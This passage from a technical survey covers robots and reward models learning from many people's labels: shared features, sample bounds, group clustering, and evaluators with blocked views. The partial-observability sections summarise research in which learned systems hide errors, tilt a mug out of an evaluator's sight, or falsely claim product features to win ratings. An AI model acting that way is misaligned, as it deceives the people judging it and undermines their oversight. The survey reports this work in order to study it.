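The bound requires strong assumptions. Everyone's labels must depend on the same $k$ features, and each feature must be a weighted sum of the raw measurements. The labels are numerical scores with random noise, whereas most of the robots described so far learn from choices. The situations that earlier people labelled must cover those the newcomer will label. The earlier people's reward weights must also cover every direction about equally, a stronger version of the full-rank condition that protects newcomers from invisible distortions. Finally, there must be at least twice as many people as features, so the theorem applies to a household learning four features only if it has at least eight members.

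The theorem also requires each earlier person to give considerably more labels than there are raw measurements. With that many labels, she could have taught the robot a rough version of her whole reward on her own. SIRL's arm recorded 2,037 numbers per trajectory, so a linear version would need thousands of labels from each earlier person. The theorem therefore shows that the newcomer can give far fewer labels, but it doesn't show a benefit for a household in which everyone has only a little time to teach.

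Later work suggests that this condition isn't essential. According to *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (2023), a learner can find good linear features from only $k + 2$ labels per person, or six for four features, if enough people take part and some set of features explains every label perfectly. Once the learner has the features, though, it still needs about $k/\varepsilon^2$ labels from each person to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best accuracy, so halving that gap takes four times as many labels.

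Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) extend the argument to preference queries in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. They also assume that people's weights are diverse and that everyone uses the same features. Their bound again has a part that shrinks as the group's answers accumulate and a part that shrinks only with a person's own answers. They prove that in the worst case no method can reduce a person's loss below the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of answers she gives. By this measure, someone with four features needs twice as many answers as someone with two to reach the same limit, however many other people have taught the robot.

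Park and colleagues also compare how many numbers the robot has to learn. With linear features, it learns about $dk + Nk$ numbers if people share features and $Nd$ if it learns every reward separately. For ten people ($N$), 100 measurements ($d$) and four features ($k$), that is 440 with sharing and 1,000 without. For three people, sharing requires more numbers, 412 compared with 300.

This seems to contradict the table for the kitchen, where sharing needed the least teaching. The two differ in what each person teaches when she works alone. In the table, Ana teaches two features separately. In the theory, she teaches only one reward over the raw measurements, and the robot never learns which features determine it. That takes fewer labels, but the robot has to start again when she asks for soup instead of coffee. So a household of three may have little reason to have the robot learn shared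 features for a single task, but much more reason if it will do many tasks.

Adding features can increase the number of labels needed for the shared part faster than the kitchen table shows. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) gives a guarantee for linear features with about $(kN + dk^3)/\varepsilon^2$ labels in total. Going from two features to four doubles each person's part but multiplies the shared part by eight. This is an upper limit, so a good method may need fewer labels, but it is another reason not to collect features that hardly anyone uses.

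Such guarantees also tend to assume that the learner finds the features and weights that jointly fit the data best. According to *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning with Shared Linear Representation* (2026), it is largely an open question whether a learner can do this in practice, even for linear features. A robot might therefore have enough labels and still learn poor features.

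### More people or more answers from each

Suppose a manufacturer can afford 1,000 answers. It could ask ten people 100 questions each or 100 people ten questions each. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on how far a model's average error in training can be from its average error over the whole population. For a large group of $m$ people who give $n$ answers each, it is roughly proportional to

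$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right)}$$

$W$ is how much the error varies from one answer to the next for the same person, and $B$ is how much the average error varies between people. Asking each person more questions reduces the effect of $W$ but not of $B$, so extra answers can't fully replace extra people. If $W$ is 0.2 and $B$ is 0.05, the bound for 100 people with ten answers each is a little over a third of the bound for ten people with 100 each. For a given total number of answers, the bound is smallest when every answer comes from a different person.

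In SIRL's grid simulation, the multi-task network learned features better from 10 users than from 50 with the same total number of answers. This seems to conflict with the bound, but the bound concerns how representative the training data are, not how many answers are needed to fit each teacher's own weights. A manufacturer could therefore ask many people similarity queries, which don't involve those weights, and ask fewer people the longer sets of preference queries.

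### Colours judged by 48 people

In a study with real people, *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) compared shared and separate learning as the number of answers grew. It assumes that everyone perceives differences between items in the same way but has a different favourite. Each item has $d$ known measurements, which a matrix shared by everyone turns into distances. Each person also has an ideal point, the imaginary item she would like best. Of any two items, she prefers the one closer to her ideal.

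The matrix contains $D = d(d+1)/2$ separate numbers and each ideal point contains $d$, so $K$ people who share the matrix need at least $d + D/K$ answers each, on average. This minimum assumes that each answer reveals exactly how much closer one item is than the other. With four measurements, one person alone needs 14 answers, while three people who share the matrix need between seven and eight each. With 32 measurements, one person alone needs 560 answers, while 33 people need 48 each. A household of three can save answers because the measurements are already known, so they only have to teach the robot how to combine them.

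Canal and colleagues tested the model on data from 48 people who had compared every pair among 37 colours. They described each colour by its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. A common matrix predicted new answers slightly better than separate ones with fewer than about 20 pairs per person, but separate matrices appeared to predict better with many more pairs. Both approaches gave each person her own ideal point, so the advantage of separate matrices suggests that people also differed in how they combined lightness and hue. Some of that advantage may also have arisen because separate matrices are more flexible and can partly make up for errors elsewhere in the model.

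Colours are easier to judge than robot motions, and a kitchen robot doesn't start with three reliable measurements of everything people care about. Separate learning could therefore need many more than 20 answers to overtake sharing. But the experiment shows that the best option can change as the same people give more answers, so a robot that starts with a shared representation may have reason to abandon it later.

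### Grouping people who want similar things

A manufacturer with thousands of customers can also need fewer labels by grouping similar customers and learning one reward model for each group. This falls between learning a single pooled model for everyone and learning a separate model for each person.

Park and colleagues describe an algorithm that does this on top of a shared representation. It looks for a small set of rewards such that each person's answers fit at least one well, and assigns each person to the reward that fits best. More groups allow closer matches, but leave each group with fewer answers to learn from. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) proposes groups for language models for similar reasons, arguing that a reward model for every user is impractical and that a single one for everybody isn't the best choice.

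Kim and colleagues apply the idea to simulated robots with a method called PREC (preference-based reward clustering). People label short stretches of movement as good or bad, which is simpler than comparing two stretches. PREC first trains an encoder, shared by all groups, on everyone's movements without these labels. It then freezes the encoder and gives each group a small network, or decoder, that turns the encoder's output into a reward. PREC uses the average reward over a stretch to predict the probability that a member of the group would call it good.

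At first PREC knows neither the groups nor their rewards, so it alternates between them. This is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard way of fitting a model when some of the information is hidden. For each person $i$ and group $c$, PREC multiplies the probabilities that the group's reward gives to the person's actual labels:

$$L_{ic} = \prod_m P(y_{im} \mid \tau_{im}, c)$$

Here $\tau_{im}$ is a stretch of movement and $y_{im}$ is the person's label for it. PREC multiplies $L_{ic}$ by a fixed weight for the group and assigns the person to the group with the highest result. It then retrains each group's decoder on its members' labels and repeats the cycle eight times.

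A robot can identify a person's group from far fewer labels than it needs to learn her reward. Suppose one group's reward gives each of her labels a probability of 0.7 and another's gives each a probability of 0.6. If the two groups have equal weights, the odds that she belongs to the first rather than the second are nearly 5 to 1 after ten labels and more than 2,000 to 1 after 50. Those 50 labels might be far too few to train a reward network from scratch.

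PREC also trains every decoder on everyone's labels, giving the decoder's current members a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of 0.05. A decoder trained only on its current members could overfit if it had just two or three of them, and then attract the wrong people in the next cycle. Kim and colleagues prove that, with fixed group weights, a cycle never worsens a measure of how well the model explains the labels. The measure therefore converges, though the resulting groups may not be the best ones.

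The leak affects small groups more than large ones. In a population of 30 people who give equal numbers of labels, a group of ten gets a total weight of 10 from its members and 1 from outsiders. A group of one gets a weight of 1 from its only member and 1.45 from the other 29 people. The leak would therefore pull a person like Ben, whose preferences nobody else shares, towards what other people want.

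Finally, PREC trains a policy, the rule that chooses the robot's movements, for each group. The policy learns from recorded movements scored by the group's reward. Park and colleagues' 2024 algorithm already formed groups and learned rewards together, as PREC does, and they describe a version that uses expectation-maximisation. Kim and colleagues believe that their joint procedure is new, but PREC's clearer contributions are the leak, the encoder trained without labels and the tests on simulated robots.

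### What PREC achieved with few labels

The tests used 30 simulated users and four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a four-legged "ant" and a running "half-cheetah". Each user scored movements by a weighted average of three features. For the hopper and the walker, these were energy efficiency, postural stability and regularity of gait. For the ant and the half-cheetah, they were postural stability, keeping direction and keeping to a target speed. A user called a movement good if its score was above 0.5. Since no weight could be negative, the users all wanted more of each feature and disagreed only about how much each one mattered. People in a kitchen may instead want opposite things, with one wanting the mug carried high and another wanting it low.

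Kim and colleagues first checked whether PREC could group similar users from 50 labels per user. They compared it with methods that analyse each user separately and then form groups. The scores below are silhouette scores, which compare a user's distance from her own group with that from the nearest other group. They range from −1 to 1, and higher is better. The researchers calculated them from users' true weights and averaged them over the four robots.

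| Method | 2 groups | 3 groups | 5 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| Grouping by the movements users liked and disliked | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| A separate network for each user, then grouping | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Grouping by average true features of liked and disliked movements | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Estimating each user's weights on the true features, then grouping | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
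| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

PREC had a slight advantage with two groups, though on the walker three of the simpler methods did slightly better than PREC. With five groups, its average score was twice that of the next best method, even though two of the alternatives had access to the true features. Those methods had to estimate each user's preferences from 50 labels before comparing users, whereas PREC could use the labels of similar users while it was still forming the groups.

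The main experiment measured how satisfied users were with the robots' resulting behaviour. Users gave 50 labels each for the hopper and the walker and 100 each for the other two robots. In some runs, the researchers added mistakes, missing answers and other kinds of noise, which altered 16 or 28 per cent of the labels. PREC learned two, three or five rewards. The alternatives were:

- a pooled reward model for all 30 users
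- RLDHP, another single reward model, which uses strong regularisation to cope with inconsistent labels
- an individual reward model for each user, trained only on that user's labels
- IdEmb, which learns a short list of numbers to identify each user
- VPL, the latent-variable method, which infers such a list from a user's labels.

When the labels had no noise, PREC with three or five groups achieved the highest satisfaction on all four robots, whether measured by the average over users, the average among the worst-off 30 per cent or the geometric mean, which falls when satisfaction is unequal. This mostly held with noisy labels too. Kim and colleagues explain that 50 or 100 labels are too few to fit a model, or even a reliable list of numbers, for each person, while a pooled model has to be fitted to labels that conflict.

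The comparison with VPL and IdEmb is less certain than the one with pooled and individual models. Both methods were originally for language, so Kim and colleagues reimplemented them for robots. Their version of VPL replaced the part of the network that reads a user's answers and simplified how it handles new users. A version tuned by VPL's own developers might have done better. Kim and colleagues also adapted RLDHP, which normally learns from pairs of movements while the robot practises, to work with good-or-bad labels on recorded movements.

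Replacing PREC's shared encoder with an ordinary network lowered satisfaction on all four robots by all three measures. Removing the leak lowered satisfaction among the walker's worst-off users from 0.481 to 0.364, but lowered the half-cheetah's average only from 0.798 to 0.790. The version without either part was the weakest in only five of the twelve comparisons, although Kim and colleagues state that it is the weakest overall. On the hopper, for example, it averaged 0.680, while the version that kept the leak but not the shared encoder averaged 0.643. The leak may therefore reduce satisfaction when the underlying features are poor.

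One entry in those results also looks wrong. For the ant without either part, the geometric mean is given as 0.421 and the ordinary average as 0.413, but a geometric mean of scores between 0 and 1 can't exceed their ordinary average. Small differences in this comparison therefore deserve some caution.

### When people give more labels

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on the hopper with between 10 and 500 labels per user. They report that PREC was well ahead of both the pooled model and individual models with 10 to 50 labels. PREC can't have led on every measure, though, because they also report that the pooled model was best or nearly best for the worst-off users when labels were scarce. The pooled model's result for these users dropped sharply as labels increased from 100 to 500. This may be because a vague reward leads to moderate behaviour that few people strongly dislike, while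 a more precise one follows the majority.

Individual models improved steadily as users gave more labels. With 500 labels per user, they had the highest average satisfaction and the highest geometric mean, ahead of every version of PREC. The best method therefore depended on how much each person had taught the robot, even with the same simulated people and the same robot.

The number of labels behind each reward helps to explain the change. If 30 users give 50 labels each and PREC divides them into three equal groups, it learns each group's reward from 500 labels. A user who gives 500 labels herself provides just as many, and all of them reflect her own preferences. Grouping saves her 450 labels, but the resulting reward is a compromise with nine other people. Once she has given enough labels of her own, grouping has little benefit for her.

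These numbers may not hold in a kitchen. No real people or physical robots took part, and every simulated user applied the same three features to the same complete state of the robot. If real users disagreed about the features themselves, the shared encoder could be less useful and the groups harder to find, and individual learning might then need fewer labels to overtake grouping. But few people would give a household robot 500 labels. At 27 seconds each, that would take nearly four hours, although a good-or-bad label is probably quicker than a query with three options.

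### The cost of checking many policies

Even when people are willing to teach, a manufacturer may not want a different policy for every customer. Kim and colleagues give the example of powered leg exoskeletons, which need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation for medical use in the United States. If each customer has her own policy, the manufacturer may have to repeat much of this work for each one. With PREC, the manufacturer decides in advance how many policies it can check and sets the number of groups to match.

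They argue for this advantage but don't measure it. Suppose a manufacturer must show with 95 per cent confidence that a policy spills coffee less than once in 1,000 trips. It would need about 3,000 test trips without a spill. Testing thirty individual policies would therefore take about 90,000 trips, compared with about 9,000 for three group policies. The manufacturer could reduce the 90,000 if one set of tests provided evidence about several individual policies, but it would first have to justify assuming that those policies had enough in common.

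Sharing a representation doesn't solve this problem, because 30 people who use the same features with different reward weights can still make the robot behave in 30 different ways. The manufacturer has to check the feature code only once, but it must still test the behaviour. Barreto and colleagues point to existing methods that build a single policy that can follow any set of reward weights, so in principle the manufacturer could test that one policy over the whole range of weights. But with four features and only five settings for each weight, there are already 625 combinations to test.

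When several people share a group policy, one member's new labels can change the group's reward, and with it the robot's behaviour for every other member. The manufacturer may then have to repeat its tests. To avoid this, the manufacturer could freeze the policies after testing and use new labels only to move people between groups. A newcomer would then need just enough labels to find the best existing policy. But if none of the policies kept the coffee away from people, the robot would have no suitable policy for Ben, however many labels he gave, until the manufacturer trained and tested another.

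## When people see different things

People answer based on what they can see, and two people in the same kitchen may see different things. The label counts so far don't account for this, because they include every answer as evidence of what a person wants. A robot that relies on them can mistake a difference in what people can see for a difference in preference.

Suppose two guests, Dina and Emil, want the same things from the robot. Each gives laptop clearance a reward weight of 2 and a short path a weight of 1. The robot asks them to choose between two paths for the mug. Path A is short and crosses the laptop, so it scores 1 for shortness and 0 for clearance. Path B is long and avoids the laptop, so it scores 0 for shortness and 1 for clearance. Path A is therefore worth 1 to each guest, and path B is worth 2.

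Dina is sitting at the table and can see the laptop. She picks B with probability 0.73 under the Bradley–Terry formula. Emil is standing behind the open fridge door, which hides the laptop, and he doesn't know it is there. He thinks the two paths differ only in length, so he picks B with probability 0.27.

The robot already knows the path weight and wants to learn the clearance weight from their answers.

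| Whose answers | Chance of picking B | Clearance weight if the robot assumes full sight | Clearance weight if the robot models each view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 0.73 | 2 | 2 |
| Emil | 0.27 | 0 | Any weight fits |
| Both, in equal numbers | 0.50 | 1 | 2, from Dina's answers alone |

With a weight of 0, the robot would carry coffee over the laptop whenever it served Emil, even if the laptop was his. With the pooled weight of 1, it would rate the two paths equally, although both guests would usually choose B if they could see the laptop.

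When the robot models Emil's blocked view, clearance cancels out of his choice. He picks B with probability 0.27 whatever his clearance weight is, so his answers contain no information about that weight. They are still good evidence about the path weight, which Dina's answers can't determine on their own because they reveal only the difference between the two weights. If Emil shuts the fridge and answers again, the robot can work out both weights from his answers alone. His earlier answers give a path weight of 1, and his later ones show that his clearance weight is 1 higher.

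To avoid the mistake, the robot must record who gave each answer and what that person could see at the time. Recording only the person isn't enough, because Emil's view changes when he shuts the fridge. Bobu and colleagues suggest taking the union of everyone's observation spaces, but the union contains both the view with the laptop and the view without it, so the robot can't determine from it which view Emil had when he answered.

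This problem affects all three ways of representing several people. A robot that learned separate representations from these answers might leave laptop clearance out of Emil's, and one that specialised a shared representation might learn to ignore clearance for him. Either way, the robot would treat an effect of the fridge door's position as a lasting fact about Emil. Grouping similar people would also go wrong. Suppose one group gives clearance a weight of 2, another gives it 0, and Emil picks A in seven answers out of ten. If the robot assumes he can see everything, the odds are about 55 to 1 that he belongs with the people who don't care about laptops, whereas the odds stay even if it models what he can see.

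### What a person believes about the part she can't see

Emil might suspect that there is a laptop behind the door. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model such suspicions. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a system learns a reward from people's judgements and then learns behaviour that scores well on it. Their evaluator sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and judges by the reward she expects under that belief:

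$$\bar R(o) = \sum_{\xi} b(\xi \mid o)\, R(\xi)$$

Here $o$ is what she observes of a path, and $b(\xi \mid o)$ is the probability she gives that the real path was $\xi$. Her choices then follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with $\bar R$ in place of the real reward.

If Emil thinks the probability that there is a laptop is $p$, he expects path B to have $p$ more clearance than path A. His answers then contain some information about his clearance weight, but less than Dina's. At $p = 0.5$, the robot needs about three of his answers to learn as much about clearance as from one of hers, measured by Fisher information (how precisely data determine a quantity). At $p = 0.2$, it needs about 21.

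The robot also has to know $p$, because it can learn only the product of $p$ and Emil's clearance weight from his answers. If $p$ is 0.5 and the robot assumes 0.4, it infers a weight of 2.5, when the true weight is 2. But if $p$ is 0.1 and the robot assumes 0.05, it infers a weight of 4. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to small errors in the learned reward, provided that a robot with the correct beliefs could have learned the reward in full. Their bound on the error becomes looser as the answers come closer to leaving part of the reward undetermined, which happens when $p$ is small.

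The problem also arises when a program learns from actions instead of answers. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) inferred people's preferences and false beliefs together from the routes they took to a restaurant. In one example, a noodle shop is closed, but the person walking towards it may not know that. If she firmly believes it is open, her route is good evidence that she likes noodles. If she doesn't believe it is open, her route is equally likely however much she likes them, so it is as uninformative as Emil's answers about laptops. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain such routes, people also mentioned causes like temptation and false beliefs rather than putting everything down to random error.

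Lang and colleagues use "ambiguity" to mean what the evaluator's answers can't determine about the rewards. They arrange her beliefs in a matrix $B$, with a row for each thing she might observe and a column for each thing that might have happened. If a change $g$ to the rewards satisfies $Bg = 0$, it averages to zero under every belief she could form, so her answers can't reveal it. Similarly, people's preferences can't reveal some distortions of shared features.

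Lang and colleagues assume a single evaluator, although they note that beliefs can differ from person to person. If several people want the same things, a change stays hidden only if none of them can detect it, so Dina's answers could resolve what Emil's leave uncertain. But if each person has her own reward weights, Dina's answers can't replace Emil's. The robot would have to give him a better view or assume that he resembles her.

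### What a robot learns if it ignores the blocked view

A system that assumes the evaluator sees everything learns to do what looks good to her. Lang and colleagues show that this can go wrong in two ways. In deceptive inflation, the system's behaviour looks better than the best behaviour would because the evaluator overestimates it more. A robot might tilt the mug behind the fridge door, where Emil can't see it. In overjustification, the evaluator underestimates the system's behaviour less than she would the best behaviour, but the system does worse. The robot might make a long detour past Emil to show him that the mug is level. Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these must occur if the behaviour that looks best differs from the behaviour that is best, provided that the same events always produce the same observation.

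Lang and colleagues tested a learner that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs on two small problems about installing software, each with two sets of beliefs. The standard method failed in all four cases, with mistakes that included hiding error messages and producing long logs the user didn't want. The learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs found the best behaviour in three cases, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck, because the evaluator's answers still left the reward ambiguous. In the fourth case, the learner still hid errors. The evaluator was a program, and the learner was given the program's exact beliefs and choice probabilities, which a household robot wouldn't have.

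Automated judges have this problem too. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) examines models that score a robot's progress from video. In one successful run, a robot opened a drawer, put a bottle opener inside and closed the drawer. The front camera showed every step, but the wrist camera faced the front of the drawer and didn't show the opener going in. Most of the models credited the run when given the front video but not when given the wrist video. A manufacturer that used these scores as labels would get conflicting labels for the same behaviour.

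Even someone with a clear view may misjudge what the robot can do. A human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that people's beliefs about a system's capabilities affect the preferences they give. Dina might choose the long path because she expects the robot to spill, even though she wouldn't mind if it carried the mug steadily over her laptop. A robot that recorded only her line of sight would overestimate her clearance weight.

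### Crediting the features a person believed in

The model by Lang and colleagues requires a probability for every possible course of events, which nobody in a kitchen works out. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a simpler version, in which a person only has beliefs about features. In the notation used for the kitchen, it becomes

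$$R_i(o_i) = w_i^\top \hat\phi_i(o_i)$$

Here $o_i$ is what person $i$ observes, and $\hat\phi_i(o_i)$ lists the feature values that she believes are present. The robot attributes her approval to those values, even if her beliefs are wrong. Lang and Forré give the example of an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes stopped in front of the ball, and evaluators watching on video thought the hand had grasped it. Given the evaluators' beliefs, the learning algorithm could have treated their approval as evidence that they wanted the hand to grasp the ball.

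A person's answers determine her reward weights if the feature values she perceives vary in every way that the real ones can. When Emil is behind the fridge door, he never believes that two paths differ in clearance, so his answers don't determine his weight for clearance. A few more queries, answered from the table, would determine it.

The robot doesn't have to use the same features as the person. Lang and Forré show that it is enough if a linear map can translate the robot's features into hers in a way that is consistent with her beliefs. The matrix $F$ in the alignment score is similar, but it doesn't have to be consistent with her beliefs. Without that requirement, a robot might translate its features perfectly into Emil's when both of them can see the laptop, and still misread the answers he gives from behind the door. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal features of large AI models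 to build the translation, but their paper is theoretical and they haven't tested this.

In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) consider the case where the learner has the blocked view. It can't observe the true state, so it keeps a probability for each possible state and computes features from those probabilities. Their bound on the error in the learned reward includes one part that shrinks as people give more answers and another that depends on how well the learner models the world. Extra answers don't reduce the second part, just as they wouldn't correct a wrong assumption about $p$ in Emil's case.

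### Giving everyone a clear view before asking

The robot could instead show Emil both paths from above, with the laptop in view, before he chooses. If he then answers as Dina does, the robot doesn't need to estimate his beliefs. It could also tell him about the laptop. In one of the studies by Merker and colleagues, naming a feature in a query helped, though it only directed people's attention.

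Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a related idea with language models that give advice. In one setting, a chatbot helps a customer choose a product whose details only the chatbot can see. If customers rate the advice immediately, the chatbot can score well by falsely claiming that a television has the resolution they want. Liang and colleagues therefore simulated the outcome of the purchase and showed it to the evaluator before asking for a rating. Satisfaction and the real value to customers both rose during training with this method, whereas with immediate ratings satisfaction rose but real value fell below zero. The evaluator in these experiments was another language model, but *RLHS* also reports gains in both measures from an online study with real people.

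A replay can show only what the robot observed. If Dina remembers filling the mug to the brim and the robot doesn't know this, showing her its camera images won't give them the same information. Queries with replays also take longer to answer, so replays may be best saved for paths where the robot predicts that the person can't see something important.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an ideal assistant must sometimes hide something from a person to communicate something more important, even when it wants exactly what the person wants. Their model has one person and one assistant, and the assistant may not need to hide anything if the two can communicate directly.

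### Estimating what a person has seen

To decide when a replay is worthwhile, the robot has to estimate what each person knows. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that does this while following a person around a simulated house. The robot keeps a map of where objects are and a second map of where it thinks the person believes they are. When it sees her, it estimates which way she is facing from her hips and shoulders, and draws lines from her position to the objects in front of her. If no wall blocks the line to an object, it assumes she has seen the object and updates the second map. When it loses sight of her, it guesses her route and updates the second map with whatever she would have seen on the way.

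In the test, a person returned home after someone had moved most of the objects, and walked through the house for about a minute. Kolb and colleagues matched the objects on the robot's estimate of her map with those on her actual map, and measured the distance between each pair. The average error was 0.356 metres per object, and giving the robot perfect information about objects, poses and routes didn't reduce it. Kolb and colleagues attribute more than a third of the error to the simulator.

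An average like this doesn't show whether the robot knows that Emil has missed the laptop. The average error would be about the same whether every object was off by 36 cm or one object in ten was off by 3.6 metres, and the second case is much worse if that object is the laptop. The simulated person also noticed everything in her view, unlike real people. Kolb and colleagues ran the system on a physical robot too, but they measured its accuracy in simulation.

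In *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning*, Hsu, Defranco and colleagues (2025) also have the robot act on its estimate of what the person knows. A person and a robot cook steaks together in a video-game kitchen. The robot assumes that the person sees 120 degrees in front of her, needs three time steps to notice an object, and remembers objects where she last saw them. It plans its movements partly to keep her informed. In one case, it walked beside her for three steps so that she would see the onion it was carrying.

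In simulations with six kitchen layouts, this planner finished in 152.1 actions on average, compared with 165.1 for a planner that assumed the person could see everything. Hsu and colleagues then had 27 people play in two of the layouts, with everything outside their field of view blacked out. In a kitchen shaped like an upside-down U, people's knowledge was significantly more accurate with the new planner ($p = 0.015$), and they interrupted their own tasks less often ($p = 0.012$). In a kitchen with a central island, neither difference was significant. People there could see most of the room whenever they delivered a dish, so the robot had little to tell them. Participants sometimes found the robot's movements confusing.

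People differ in how wide a view they take in, and the robot may not know it in advance. Fu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *In View or Out of View?*, present a method that infers a person's viewing angle from her actions. The robot starts with several possible angles $\theta$ and a probability $b(\theta)$ for each. After every action $a$, it updates them using a model of how someone with that angle would behave:

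$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) \propto P(a \mid \text{history}, \theta)\; b_{\text{old}}(\theta)$$

Suppose Emil puts a wet pan down next to the laptop. People do this one time in ten when they can see the laptop and half the time when they can't. If the odds that he can't see it were even before, they are now 5 to 1.

The robot then adjusts its usual behaviour to spend more or less time in the person's view, depending on a setting the designer chooses. In a simulated cooking game with three orders to deliver, staying in view raised the average number of dishes from 1.16 to 1.40 with one standard policy and from 0.69 to 1.06 with another. In a driving game where the robots were the surrounding cars, people did better when the robots kept out of view.

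Twelve people then played both games through a mask that limited their view to 30 or 60 degrees. In the cooking game, they completed 11.75 subtasks on average when the robot stayed in view and 3.17 with its usual policy. Ten of the 12 liked the in-view version best. The large gain in subtasks is partly due to the game's rules, which let participants choose to look for an item only after seeing the robot carry it. The usual policy was also the weakest of the three in the simulations. In the driving game, average collisions per session fell from 1.25 to 1.17 when cars stayed out of view, a difference of one collision among all 12 people.

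Fu and colleagues warn that a robot may attribute an action to the wrong cause unless it considers the person's view and her task together. This is a serious problem for learning preferences because Emil's answers fit both a man who sees the laptop and doesn't mind and a man who minds but can't see it. The robot can't use them to estimate both his view and his clearance weight. The wet pan has the same two explanations. Fu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that their robot already has a good model of how people behave. Geometry, which Kolb and colleagues use, is safer evidence of his view because where Emil stands and which way he faces usually have little to do with how much he cares about laptops.

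All three studies involve only one person at a time. Kolb and colleagues describe their method as scalable, and a robot could keep a separate map for each member of a household. But their robot followed the person whose beliefs it was estimating. If it followed Dina into the next room, it would have to guess what Emil was seeing in the kitchen. Planning also becomes harder with more people. If ten objects can each be in one of two places, the kitchen has 1,024 possible arrangements. Including one person's beliefs makes about a million combinations, and including three people's makes about a trillion. Hsu and colleagues already needed simplifications to plan in real time for one person.

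### Moving so that several people understand

Roboticists call a movement legible if someone watching can quickly tell what the robot is about to do. For example, a robot reaching for one of two cups might swing wide of the other. Fu and colleagues point out that researchers studying legible motion generally assume that the person is watching. When several people watch from different places, the same swing may be obvious to one and invisible to another.

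Suppose the robot is about to put the mug down at the far right of the table, and the only other free space is at the near left. From where they sit, Dina can judge only left from right, and Emil can judge only near from far. The robot can exaggerate its path by 4 units in total. Assume that a person who can see $x$ units of exaggeration assigns probability $e^x/(e^x + 1)$ to the correct place.

| How the robot exaggerates | Dina's belief in the correct place | Emil's belief in the correct place | Average |
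|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units sideways | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 2 units sideways and 2 in depth | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The compromise is better because the first few units are more convincing than the last few. When people differ only in viewing angle, one movement can often inform everyone reasonably well.

Showing people which object it is reaching for is harder for the robot when they know about different objects. Suppose there are three cups in a row and the robot is reaching for the middle one. Dina can't see the cup on the right, and Emil can't see the one on the left. If the robot swings 2 units to the right, Dina assigns a probability of 0.88 to the middle cup being the target, because the only alternative she knows of is the left one. Emil thinks the robot is going for the right-hand cup, and his probability for the middle one falls to 0.12. Under this formula, the probabilities they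 assign to the middle cup add up to 1 however far the robot swings, so any swing that helps one of them misleads the other equally. The robot would do better to point out the hidden cups.

The robot could also address people one after another. According to *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), people read a humanoid robot's gaze and posture as signs of what it intends, so a glance at Emil might be meant for him alone. The robot in the steak kitchen took three extra steps to show one person what it was carrying. Showing three people would take three extra steps if they were all looking the same way, but at least nine if their views didn't overlap.

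People may also disagree about whether they want to see the robot at all. Two of the 12 participants in the cooking game liked it best when it stayed out of view. Fu and colleagues' method has one setting for visibility, but a robot could give each person her own:

$$\text{cost}(a) = -\log \pi(a) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, C_i(a)$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the robot's usual policy gives to action $a$, and $C_i(a)$ is the share of the next few seconds that the robot expects to spend in person $i$'s view. A negative $\lambda_i$ makes the robot favor actions in that person's view, and a positive one makes it avoid them. If Dina's $\lambda$ is −1 and Emil's is 1, their effects cancel for an action in full view of both, while an action that only Dina can see scores better than it would under the usual policy alone. None of the studies described here has tested this kind of rule or any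 other way of moving for several observers.

### One explanation for everyone or one for each person

When movement isn't enough, the robot can explain itself in words. Hsu and colleagues cite Chakraborti, Sreedharan and others (2017), who treat an explanation as a way to reconcile the listener's model of a task with the robot's, and Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), who adapt explanations of a robot's behaviour to the user's expertise. With several listeners, the robot has to reconcile several models, and it can give everyone the same message or each person a different one.

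Suppose the robot takes the long path to the table. This makes sense only to someone who knows that a laptop is on the short path and that the mug is full. Dina can see the laptop but thinks the mug is empty. Emil filled the mug but can't see the laptop. Ana has just come in and knows neither fact.

| How the robot explains itself | Facts it has to state | Facts people hear, in total |
|---|---|---|
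| One message to everyone, aloud | 2 | 6 |
| A private message to each person | 4 | 4 |
| A tailored message to each person, aloud | 4 | 12 |

If the robot gives everyone the same message, it states each fact only once, but people hear things they already know. Private messages tailored to each person avoid this, but the robot has to repeat any fact that several people need. Tailoring has both disadvantages if everyone is in the same room, because they all hear every message. It makes more sense when people carry phones, arrive at different times, or shouldn't all hear the same things.

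A common message is also less sensitive to mistakes about who knows what. Suppose the robot is right 90 per cent of the time about whether a person knows a fact, and its errors are independent. With private messages, it has to notice four gaps in people's knowledge, so everyone gets a full explanation only about 66 per cent of the time. With a common message, it includes a fact if it judges that at least one person lacks it. Two people lack each fact, so the robot would include both facts about 98 per cent of the time.

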